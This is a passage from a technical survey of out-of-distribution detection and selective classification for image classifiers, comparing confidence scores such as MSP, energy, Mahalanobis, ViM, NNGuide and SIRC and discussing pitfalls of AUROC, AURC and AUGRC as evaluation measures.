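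Pretraining on more data can also reverse the order of the scores. SwinV2-B comes in a version trained only on ImageNet and a version pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. In the ImageNet-only version, energy accepted 66.2% of OOD images and the Mahalanobis score accepted 47.9%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k changed these figures to 35.5% and 41.6%. For ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the same pretraining took energy from far worse than MSP (90.9% against 61.4%) to slightly better (40.1% against 41.7%).

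The training loss can have an even larger effect. Supervised contrastive training pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes those of different classes apart. The table compares two versions of ResNet-50.

| Score | Ordinary training | Supervised contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |
| ViM | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
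| Mahalanobis, unit length | 52.0% | 44.5% |

A random score would accept 95% of OOD images at this threshold. Energy did no better than random with ordinary training, nor did the Mahalanobis score with contrastive training. Contrastive losses usually compare features by angle, which leaves their length largely uncontrolled. That would explain why scaling features to unit length helps the Mahalanobis score so much after contrastive training.

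A loss can also act directly on the length of the logit vector, which ordinary cross-entropy training tends to increase. The logit normalization of Wei and colleagues replaces the logits in the training loss with

z / (τ‖z‖)

where τ is a small constant. Making z longer no longer changes the loss, so the network can lower it only by changing the direction of z. The constant has to be small because the scaled logits are otherwise too close together. With ten classes and τ = 1, the highest possible probability is only 24%. With τ = 0.1, it is above 99.9%.

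Wei and colleagues found that this change improved OOD detection with output-based scores, including MSP, so a latent-space score's lead over MSP on an ordinarily trained network may shrink after such training. Changes to training can also help latent-space scores. Müller and Hein describe later methods that train with features scaled to unit length and then use the norm from before scaling as the OOD score, although this norm is often a poor score after ordinary training.

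In the VGG-13 experiments, training with a loss that lets the network assign probability to an extra "abstain" class brought the Mahalanobis and residual scores into top groups on far OOD images, where the cosine score and fDBD otherwise dominated. The average collapse measurements can stay similar when the loss changes this way, so they don't capture all of training's effects on the features.

### Near and far results

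OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, reports near and far OOD results separately. For ImageNet, its near sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, and its far sets contain textures and photographs from iNaturalist and OpenImages. Averaging Müller and Hein's results within each group, for three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, gives the following shares of OOD images accepted.

| Score | ConvNeXtV2-B near / far | SwinV2-B near / far | DeiT3-B near / far |
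|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51% / 27% | 56% / 35% | 67% / 48% |
| Energy | 39% / 19% | 43% / 30% | 61% / 51% |
| Mahalanobis | 42% / 14% | 70% / 23% | 63% / 25% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 35% / 12% | 47% / 13% | 51% / 20% |

On all three networks, energy was better than the plain Mahalanobis score on near OOD images and worse on far ones. The same reversal appeared on VGG-13, where logit-based scores did better near the training data and geometric scores did better farther away. Scaling the features to unit length removed the reversal on two of the three networks, but on SwinV2-B energy kept a small lead on near OOD images.

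An average over near and far sets would hide this reversal, and a different number of sets in each group would change which score came first. The ranking also depends on where the boundary between the groups is drawn. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated their analysis with OpenOOD's two groups for the CIFAR datasets. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the top group of scores on far OOD images then contained eight scores. With three groups, it contained only the residual score and ViM, while kernel reconstruction error led on the mid sets.

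AUROC results for a smaller network show a less regular pattern. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports several post-hoc scores for one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD sets were house numbers, random noise, and 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to the CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives AUROC_OOD in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-100 classes | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.7 | 85.9 | 91.4 |
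| Energy | 85.5 | 83.8 | 94.8 |
| k-NN | 84.9 | 85.0 | 99.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.5 | 60.7 | 85.6 |

Energy was best on the CIFAR-100 classes, MSP on house numbers and k-NN on noise. The Mahalanobis score was worst on all three. Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 88.9% for it on house numbers with other CIFAR-10 networks, 28 points higher than the result here. The network used here may partly explain the gap, since its 87% accuracy is low for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A single result like this is therefore weak evidence about the Mahalanobis score in general.

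Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say that latent-space scores can beat softmax-based ones, depending on how varied the data are and how the classes are structured. As evidence, they cite OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark of medical images, and an earlier medical study.

### Does tightening the classes hurt OOD detection?

Ray found that tightening the classes with CenterLoss made OOD detection worse, even though neural collapse, which also tightens classes, seems to favor some geometric scores. CenterLoss adds a penalty to the training loss for the squared distance between each image's features and the center of its class.

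As intended, the penalty raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them, from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy hardly changed, at 93.1% without CenterLoss and 93.4% with it. But the average AUROC_OOD over the same three kinds of OOD images fell from 94.8% without CenterLoss to 93.7% with it.

These figures come from a small extra network that combined the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine similarity to the class means and the softmax entropy, not from the Mahalanobis score alone. Ray trained this network on ID images, random noise and 5,000 house-number images, none of which were in the test set. The network had therefore been trained on the same kinds of images as two of the three OOD test sets.

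The comparison also rests on a single training run without CenterLoss. Five runs with CenterLoss had a mean AUROC_OOD of 93.4% and a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If runs without it vary as much, the single result of 94.8% could be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger on the CIFAR-100 classes, where the five runs averaged 89.3% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the run without CenterLoss reached 90.8%. That difference would be significant at the 5% level on its own, but it is the most favorable result from three OOD sets.

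Ray suggests two explanations. The first is that CenterLoss compresses the space between classes, leaving less room for OOD features to stand out. This is hard to reconcile with the higher ratio, because the Mahalanobis score measures distance relative to the spread within classes. The second is that the covariance estimate becomes unreliable when the classes are very tight. This is consistent with the score's use of the inverse of S, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

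Even if the harm is real, it doesn't contradict the neural-collapse account, which concerns how the scores rank on a network, not how high their AUROCs are. Suppose tightening the classes lowered energy's AUROC from 90% to 84% and the cosine score's from 88% to 86%. Both scores would detect OOD images less well, but the cosine score would now rank first.

CenterLoss also encourages only one part of neural collapse. It pulls features toward their class centers, but it has no term that spreads the centers evenly or lines them up with the weights. It does not control where OOD features go either. A network could map unfamiliar images close to a class center, and tighter classes would then not help to separate them from the training images.

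The contrastively trained ResNet-50 uses a loss that both tightens the classes and pushes them apart. With MSP, energy and the unit-length Mahalanobis score, it accepted fewer OOD images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but with ViM and the plain Mahalanobis score, it accepted more. The two networks also differ in other ways, but the comparison makes it unlikely that tighter classes hurt every OOD score.

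## When does AUROC give a misleading comparison?

AUROC compares two confidence scores fairly if both rank the same predictions and the test labels are correct. Retraining the classifier, rounding the probabilities or testing on a flawed OOD set can give the worse score a higher AUROC. Even a fair comparison averages over all thresholds, although an engineer will use only one.

### When each score comes with its own classifier

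A method that changes the classifier's predictions also changes which ones count as correct or incorrect when its AUROC_f is computed. Jaeger and colleagues give ConfidNet as an example. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class, and it uses this estimate as the confidence score. Its inventors reported that it had a higher AUROC_f on the CIFAR datasets than MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result on CIFAR-100, with 88.9% for ConfidNet and 87.5% for dropout. But averaging over dropout runs made the classifier more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.3%, so ConfidNet had about 220 more errors to detect among the 10,000 test images.

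Extra errors can raise AUROC_f if they are easy to detect. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors, of which 20 score below every correct prediction and the other 80 each score below 80% of the correct predictions. AUROC_f is then 0.84. If better training corrects the 20 easy errors, AUROC_f falls to 0.80 or slightly less, even though the system has improved.

The simplest remedy is to compare post-hoc scores on the same classifier. When a method can't be separated from its training, researchers can report each network's accuracy and its AUROC_f with plain MSP, which shows how much of the difference comes from the network. Ranking complete systems requires a measure that includes accuracy.

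### Counting the errors that get through

A silent failure is a wrong prediction that the system accepts. Suppose a system accepts 800 of 1,000 predictions and 40 of those are wrong. Three quantities describe it at this threshold:

- Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, here 80%.
- Selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, here 40/800 = 5%.
- Generalized risk is the number of silent failures divided by all predictions, here 40/1,000 = 4%.

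The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over coverages from 0 to 1. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging the generalized risk instead, which gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Lower values are better for both metrics.

AUGRC depends only on accuracy (acc) and AUROC_f:

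AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

To derive this formula, we draw two random inputs, one to be judged and one whose score sets the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first is an error and scores higher than the second. Both are errors with probability (1 − acc)², and the first then scores higher half the time. The first is an error and the second is correct with probability acc × (1 − acc), and the first then scores higher with probability 1 − AUROC_f. Adding the probabilities of the two cases gives the formula.

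A system with 90% accuracy and an AUROC_f of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0140, while one with 95% accuracy and an AUROC_f of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0084. The second system has the lower AUROC_f but lets through fewer silent failures. Averaged over thresholds, it lets through about 8 per 1,000 inputs, compared with 14 for the first.

The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100. Traub and colleagues measured an AUGRC of 0.0575 for ConfidNet and 0.0531 for MSP with Monte Carlo dropout, so MSP with dropout misses fewer errors. Its AURC is also lower, at 0.0670 compared with 0.0727 for ConfidNet.

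For one fixed classifier, accuracy is constant, so AUGRC equals a constant minus acc × (1 − acc) × AUROC_f. The multiplier is positive, so AUGRC and AUROC_f rank any set of post-hoc scores identically. At 90% accuracy, raising AUROC_f by one point lowers AUGRC by 0.0009. Switching to AUGRC therefore can't change whether MSP or the Mahalanobis score ranks higher on the same network and test set. The two rankings can differ when researchers average over several classifiers, because acc × (1 − acc) gives each classifier a different weight.

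The formula also applies to test sets with new classes if every prediction on an OOD input counts as an error. Then acc is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, and the pooled AUROC replaces AUROC_f.

### The dispute over AURC

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC in 2022. Several of them, including Jaeger, later co-authored the 2024 paper that rejects AURC because of how much weight it gives to the most confident errors.

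When n predictions are ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank t is accepted at every coverage of t/n or higher. It adds 1/j to the selective risk when the system accepts j predictions, so it adds (1/n) Σ_{j=t..n} 1/j to AURC. Its contribution to AUGRC is (n − t + ½)/n², which decreases linearly with t. The table gives both contributions, multiplied by 1,000, for n = 1,000.

| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
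|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The most confident error counts as much as 11 errors in the middle of the ranking in AURC, but only as much as two in AUGRC. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derived an error's AURC weight for an infinitely large test set in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If a share G of inputs has lower confidence than the error, its weight is −ln(1 − G), which has no upper limit. Its weight in AUGRC is G.

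AURC can therefore prefer a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Take three systems that each make ten predictions:

| System | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC_f | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| B | 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

System C makes more errors than system A and ranks them worse, but has a better AURC because A's most confident prediction is wrong.

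Traub and colleagues found a similar case on CIFAR-10 when they compared the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout predictions with DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and higher AUROC_f, but worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors had very high confidence scores and produced the first peaks in its risk curve. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the test labels. Across the benchmark, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

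Some researchers still use AURC. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) considered AUGRC but kept a version of AURC as their main measure of ranking. They want to emphasize confident errors, because malware that a classifier confidently labels harmless stays accepted even at a strict threshold. The choice made little difference to their results, since the two measures ranked the methods similarly (a rank correlation of 0.91). Zhou and colleagues describe the criticism but still treat AURC as a sound target for estimation and training.

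Recent papers also differ in the measures they use. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) uses AUGRC as its primary outcome, while *ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares confidence with feature distance, reports AUROC_f and AURC. AURC's weights make sense for a system that will accept only its most confident predictions, but AURC is hard to defend for a general benchmark because a handful of doubtful labels can reverse a comparison.

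These measures don't distinguish minor errors from serious ones if they count every error as 1. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes more serious errors, and extends the result to any measure that depends only on which ranked predictions are wrong. The breast ultrasound study therefore also counts the malignant cases that the system accepts as benign. Researchers can make AUGRC account for severity by replacing the 1 for each error with a severity weight, but the formula based on AUROC_f then no longer applies.

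### Probabilities that round to 1

Computers store probabilities with limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, and anything closer to 1 rounds to 1. With two classes, the larger probability rounds to 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17, or about 8 in 16-bit format. Inputs with gaps of 20 and 30 then have the same MSP, and if one is classified correctly and the other wrongly, the pair counts as half in AUROC_f.

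Maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance don't saturate, so rounding puts MSP in particular at a disadvantage. This matters most for accurate, confident networks. Jaeger and colleagues measured the AUROC_f of MSP at three numerical precisions (all values are percentages).

| Network and dataset | MSPs rounded to 1, at 32 bits | AUROC_f, 16 bits | AUROC_f, 32 bits | AUROC_f, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
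| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 69.30 | 85.85 | 94.90 |
| Vision transformer, house numbers | 47.2 | 68.75 | 83.55 | 88.14 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30.3 | 79.29 | 90.10 | 90.29 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 91.98 | 93.73 | 93.73 |

Rounding alone can reverse a comparison between an output-based and a latent-space score. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC_f of 90.4%, which would be more than four points above MSP's at 32 bits but is more than four points below it at 64 bits.

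The number of ties alone does not determine how much AUROC_f falls. On CIFAR-100, almost a third of the values rounded to 1, but AUROC_f fell by only 0.2 points, probably because few of the tied predictions were errors. On CIFAR-10, a nine-point loss requires at least a fifth of the errors to be among the ties.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. The conversion is safer, because temperature can change the MSP ranking when there are more than two classes. A third option avoids the problem altogether. If g_k is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class k, the score

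−log Σ_{k ≠ top} exp(−g_k)

ranks inputs exactly as MSP does, but it keeps growing as the gaps grow. Herzog and colleagues use an equivalent formula for their two-class networks. None of these remedies can restore detail that an engineer has already lost by saving the logits in 16-bit format.

The handling of ties also affects AURC. Jaeger and colleagues found existing code that processed tied predictions in arbitrary order, which added noise to the result. *ShiftGuard* instead uses the expected risk over random orderings of the tied predictions. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the corresponding weights for AUGRC.

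### Equal areas, different thresholds

Two scores can have the same AUROC but very different error rates at the threshold in use. Suppose score A places 10% of OOD images above every ID image and the other 90% below them all. Score B places 10% of ID images below every OOD image and the other 90% above them all. Both order 90% of the ID-OOD pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.9.

| Measure | Score A | Score B |
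|---|---|---|
| AUROC_OOD | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted | 10% | 100% |
| ID images rejected when 95% of OOD images are rejected | 100% | 10% |
| Partial AUROC up to an FPR of 5% | 0 | 0.90 |

The second row is the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% recall (true positive rate), often written FPR95, with ID images as the positive group. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses this convention. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD, which corresponds to the third row. Swapping the positive group doesn't change AUROC, but it reverses which of these two scores has the better FPR95. An FPR95 figure is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states which group is positive.

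Partial AUROC covers a range of thresholds instead of a single one. It is the area under part of the ROC curve, for instance where the FPR is at most a. Dividing by a gives the average true positive rate in that range:

partial AUROC = (1/a) ∫ TPR d(FPR), from FPR = 0 to a

Score A accepts no ID images until it has accepted 10% of the OOD images, so its partial AUROC up to an FPR of 5% is zero, but its partial area above a TPR of 95% would be higher than the other score's. When two ROC curves cross, a small change in the range can change which score ranks higher, so researchers should choose the range based on the application before they see the results.

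The rarity of OOD inputs also affects what share of a system's rejections are correct, although it doesn't affect AUROC. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The system then rejects 495 ID inputs, so even if it rejects every OOD input, 83% of its rejections are ID inputs.

Herzog and colleagues set the rejection threshold using only past data, as an operator would have to. At the start of each month, they chose the threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. For most of the malware classifiers, rejection lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on the remaining apps, because it removed correct malware detections faster than it removed errors. This can happen even when AUROC_f is above 0.5, because AUROC_f treats errors on malware and on harmless apps alike.

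### OOD images that contain familiar objects

AUROC_OOD assumes that no image in the OOD set contains any of the training classes. In 2023, *In or Out?* tested this assumption for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include many everyday objects, by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and leaving out unclear cases.

| OOD set | Share showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
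| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to categories that overlap with ImageNet, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others happen to contain an object from an ImageNet category, such as the zebras in many of the "striped" images in Textures.

If the familiar images score like ordinary ID images and make up a share c of the OOD set, a score with a true AUROC of A gets

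(1 − c) × A + c/2

Because of contamination, a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only 79% on SSB-hard, and a ten-point AUROC gap between two confidence scores would shrink to six points. SSB-hard is one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, while two of OpenOOD's three far-OOD sets are almost free of contamination. Contamination therefore makes near-OOD detection look harder than it is.

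Contamination can also reverse a ranking, because it lowers the AUROC of scores and networks that recognize familiar objects. Suppose half the OOD set is contaminated. A score with a true AUROC of 0.90 that ranks the contaminated images like ID images has a measured AUROC of only 0.70. A score with a true AUROC of 0.85 that ranks them as low as real OOD images still measures 0.85, so it looks better. *In or Out?* shows a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it. The image counted against a vision transformer, which confidently recognized the pole, an ImageNet class, and in favor of a weaker ResNet-50, which missed the pole and had low confidence.

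The effect was larger for the latent-space score than for the output-based one. On a vision transformer, removing the familiar images from Species lowered FPR95 by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score and 25.6 for MSP. On Places, the reductions were 26.3 and 19.6 points. Using the original sets had therefore understated the Mahalanobis score's performance relative to MSP's by about seven points.

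The remedy is manual inspection. *In or Out?* checked all 5,879 images in its NINCO set this way. Liang and colleagues describe a larger alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. People checked it for ImageNet objects and removed them.

### Averages and tuning

Which score has the higher average AUROC can depend on the mix of OOD sets. Suppose one score gets 70% on near sets and 98% on far sets, and another gets 78% and 93%. The second has the higher average with one set of each kind (85.5% to 84%), but the first does with one near set and three far sets (91% to 89.3%). Reporting results for each set lets readers apply the mix they expect. Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding an OOD score to MSP helped clearly under far shifts but only marginally under near shifts, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

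Some scores have a higher AUROC_OOD partly because they were tuned for the OOD images in the test. Examples are ODIN, through its settings, and the Mahalanobis score, for which Anthony and Kamnitsas chose an early layer. Such results are weak evidence of how well a score detects an unexpected change, and comparing them with MSP is unfair if MSP was not tuned.

Tuning can produce an apparent gain even when all settings are equally good. If 20 settings have the same true AUROC and their estimates have independent standard errors of one point, the best will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average. Estimates from the same images are correlated, which makes the gain smaller. Testing on held-out images from each OOD set removes this bias, but the score is still tuned to that kind of image. A stricter test is to choose settings using ID data, artificial outliers or entirely different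 OOD datasets, with the same data available to every score.

### Measures that evaluate the whole decision

Li and colleagues propose two measures for systems that use one score to detect OOD inputs and another to detect errors, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an input only if it passes both. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. DS-F1 ("DS" stands for double scoring) is the highest value of

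2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

over all pairs of thresholds. DS-AURC extends AURC in a similar way, counting each accepted OOD input as an error and using the lowest risk found at each level of coverage. For the two CIFAR-100 networks that each won one task, both measures preferred the one with standard training over the one with CutMix.

Both measures use the thresholds that work best on the test data. An engineer can set either threshold low enough to accept every input, so two scores can never do worse than one by these measures. A small improvement is therefore weak evidence that the second score helps. Choosing the thresholds on separate data would be a fairer test. The results also depend on the share of OOD inputs in the test set, as with any pooled measure.

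Paplhám and colleagues argue that AUROC_OOD is the wrong test for scores meant to measure a model's ignorance. They instead use regret, which is the model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. Suppose people label an image "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%. A classifier that answers "cat" has a 40% chance of being wrong but no regret, because no classifier could do better. One that answers "dog" has a 60% chance of being wrong and a regret of 20 percentage points.

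In tests of 14 methods on datasets with repeated human labels, including CIFAR-10H (the relabeled CIFAR-10 test images), ranking the methods by regret gave a very different order from ranking them by OOD detection. Some methods near the top on one criterion were near the bottom on another. The ideal score for limiting both error and regret is provably a weighted sum of the unavoidable error and the regret. Measuring regret requires many labels per image, which few datasets have, and human labels from the training classes can't provide a reference for an image that belongs to none of them.

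## Does combining output and latent scores fix their weaknesses?

Combining the two kinds of score fixes some of their weaknesses. Adding a latent-space score to an output-based one often raises AUROC_OOD, and a formula called SIRC does this with almost no loss in error detection. But no combination helps when a network maps OOD inputs to the same features as training inputs, because both kinds of score depend on those features.

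### Adding a residual to the logits

ViM treats "none of the training classes" as an extra class with its own logit. Wang and colleagues compute this extra logit by scaling the residual, the distance from h to the main subspace of the training features:

z_0 = α × residual

The method appends z_0 to the ordinary logits, applies softmax, and uses the probability of the extra class as the OOD score. The constant α is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual, which makes z_0 about as large as a typical top logit. Without this scaling, a small residual would hardly affect the softmax.

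The log-odds of the extra class are z_0 − log Σ_k exp(z_k), so as a confidence score, ViM ranks inputs exactly as

energy − α × residual

does. In other words, ViM is a weighted sum of two existing scores. Suppose the training images have an average maximum logit of 10 and an average residual of 5, so α is 2. An ID image with an energy score of 10.5 and a residual of 5 scores 0.5. An OOD image with an energy score of 12 and a residual of 8 scores −4, although energy alone would rank it above the ID image.

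The table shows AUROC_OOD in percent for BiT, the ImageNet network on which the residual did well on textures and badly on iNaturalist. ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool OOD detectors.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.8 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 63.6 | 78.5 |
| Residual | 80.6 | 97.7 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.1 | 97.3 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 86.6 |
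| ViM | 91.5 | 98.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 90.9 |

ViM beat both of its parts on every set. It also had the highest mean on all six networks Wang and colleagues tested, although it led the Mahalanobis score by only 0.2 points on two of them. They found it easy to adjust α to suit one kind of OOD image but hard to improve results on all kinds at once.

ViM does not fix the weakness of latent-space scores at finding errors. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, it was almost ten points worse than MSP at finding them, mostly because energy was already eight points worse.

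### Multiplying by similarity to neighbors

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed NNGuide to detect both OOD inputs that fall between classes, such as a fox shown to a cat-dog classifier, and confident ones far from the training data. It multiplies energy by similarity to nearby training images:

NNGuide = s(x) × (1/k) Σ_{i=1..k} s_i cos(h_i, h)

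Here s(x) is the input's energy score, and h_i and s_i are the features and energy score of a stored training image. The sum runs over the k stored images with the largest values of s_i cos(h_i, h). Weighting by s_i favors neighbors that the network classifies confidently, which reduces the influence of outliers in the training data. Park and colleagues store 1% of the training images and set k to 10.

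When an input has an energy score of 12 and its neighbors have energy scores of 10, it scores 108 if its average cosine is 0.9 and 60 if it is 0.5. The table gives AUROC_OOD in percent for four ImageNet networks, averaged over five OOD sets.

| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | ViT-B/16 | RegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.4 | 79.5 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Energy | 90.8 | 68.9 | 89.0 | 93.1 |
| k-NN | 90.2 | 75.2 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
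| ViM | 93.0 | 73.6 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| NNGuide | 92.9 | 81.3 | 92.1 | 95.9 |

NNGuide beat both energy and k-NN on all four networks. On MobileNet, it scored six points higher than the better of the two, while ViM did worse than k-NN. The exact margins are uncertain because more than half of the images in Places, one of the five OOD sets, may show an ImageNet class.

Multiplying the scores does not fully correct overconfidence far from the training data, because the cosine depends only on direction. An OOD input with a long feature vector in a familiar direction can still score higher than typical training images. Park and colleagues prove that NNGuide is at most zero for inputs far enough from all the stored features. However, the proof requires a distance of at least 2 between unit-length vectors, so every stored vector must point exactly opposite the input. This cannot happen with features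 taken straight from ReLU units, because they have no negative entries and their cosines therefore cannot be negative.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) for systems that should reject both ID errors and OOD inputs. It combines a softmax-based score S₁ with a feature score S₂:

C = −(S₁max − S₁)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ is MSP or negative entropy, and S₁max is its maximum, which is 1 for MSP and 0 for negative entropy. S₂ is the residual score or the feature norm. Xia and Bouganis set a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S₂ on ID data, so they don't need OOD images to choose a and b.

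The difference S₁max − S₁ measures doubt about the label. SIRC multiplies it by a factor that depends on S₂ and negates the product, so more doubt gives a lower score C. If S₂ is t standard deviations above its ID mean, the factor is 1 + exp(−(t + 3)). The table shows C for a prediction with an MSP of 0.95. The last column gives the MSP at which an image with an average S₂ would get the same C.

| S₂ | Factor | C | Equivalent MSP |
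|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ above the mean | 1.02 | −0.051 | 0.95 |
| at the mean | 1.05 | −0.052 | 0.95 |
| 1σ below | 1.14 | −0.057 | 0.95 |
| 3σ below | 2.00 | −0.100 | 0.90 |
| 5σ below | 8.39 | −0.419 | 0.60 |

When S₂ is within one standard deviation of its mean, the factor varies only from 1.02 to 1.14. This variation can reverse the ranking of two images only if their values of 1 − MSP differ by less than about 12%, so an image with an MSP of 0.92 still ranks above one with an MSP of 0.90. When S₂ is very low, the factor grows exponentially, and a prediction with a high MSP loses its high rank.

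#### Comparison with a plain sum

A plain sum, S₁ + cS₂, gives S₂ the same weight for every image. To lower the last image in the table from 0.95 to 0.60, the sum has to subtract 0.07 for each standard deviation S₂ falls below its mean. Suppose one ID image has a correct label, an MSP of 0.90 and an S₂ one standard deviation below the mean. Another has a wrong label, an MSP of 0.80 and an S₂ one standard deviation above the mean.

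| Score | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Plain sum | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SIRC | −0.114 | −0.204 |

The sum ranks the wrong prediction higher, while SIRC keeps MSP's order. The residual and the feature norm contain almost no information about errors, so variation in S₂ among ID images mostly adds noise to a sum. Xia and Bouganis note that adding a constant to S₂ completely changes how a product, S₁ × S₂, behaves. It does not change SIRC, because its parameter a shifts by the same constant.

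#### What SIRC gains and costs

On three convolutional networks, SIRC lowered the AUROC for finding errors by less than 0.2 points. The table gives the AUROC in percent for separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images, using the ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. SIRC here combines MSP with the residual.

| OOD set | Residual | MSP | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91.3 | 89.3 | 98.2 |
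| Textures | 82.8 | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| iNaturalist | 40.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Similar ImageNet classes | 44.3 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Colonoscopy frames | 38.1 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| Mean of nine sets | 58.5 | 91.0 | 92.6 |

SIRC gained most where the residual score was useful and lost little where it was worse than chance. The residual score tended to be higher on colonoscopy frames than on ID images, so the factor SIRC computes from it stayed near 1 and SIRC behaved like MSP. ViM was less robust. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified ID images, it accepted 44.6% of the colonoscopy frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone.

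Compared with MSP, SIRC gains 1.6 points on OOD images and loses at most 0.2 on errors, so it does better as long as errors make up less than about 88% of the inputs to reject. The limit for ViM was about 12%. If a network makes 190 errors per 1,000 ID images, about 25 OOD images are enough for SIRC to beat MSP. The mean gain is modest, though, and a user who expects OOD images like the similar ImageNet classes would gain nothing.

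SIRC also does little about the most extreme overconfidence. If an OOD input has an MSP of 0.999999, then 1 − MSP is 0.000001, and even with S₂ five standard deviations below the mean, C is only −0.000008. That is still higher than the score of an ID image with an MSP of 0.9999. If MSP rounds to exactly 1, C is zero whatever the value of S₂.

#### When a sum is the right answer

The weakness of plain sums comes from what they add. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the optimal rejection score is in fact a weighted sum. Let r(x) be the probability that the label is right for an ID input. Suppose that accepting an ID error costs 1, accepting an OOD input costs some fixed amount, and rejecting an ID input costs ε. Comparing the expected costs at x and dividing by the ID density gives the rule to accept when

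(1 − r(x)) + λ p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) < ε

where λ increases with the share of OOD inputs and their cost. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule, which reduces to pure error detection or pure OOD detection for particular costs.

The density ratio in this rule is close to zero for ordinary ID inputs and large only where OOD inputs are common. A raw residual is a poor substitute because it also varies among ordinary ID inputs. The exponential in SIRC has roughly the right shape, but SIRC multiplies it by the doubt, whereas the optimal rule adds the density ratio to the doubt. Adding the exponential instead would let a very unusual S₂ outweigh a softmax probability near 1, which would remove the blind spot. The engineer would then have to choose λ, which depends on how many OOD inputs will arrive.

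### Two thresholds in sequence

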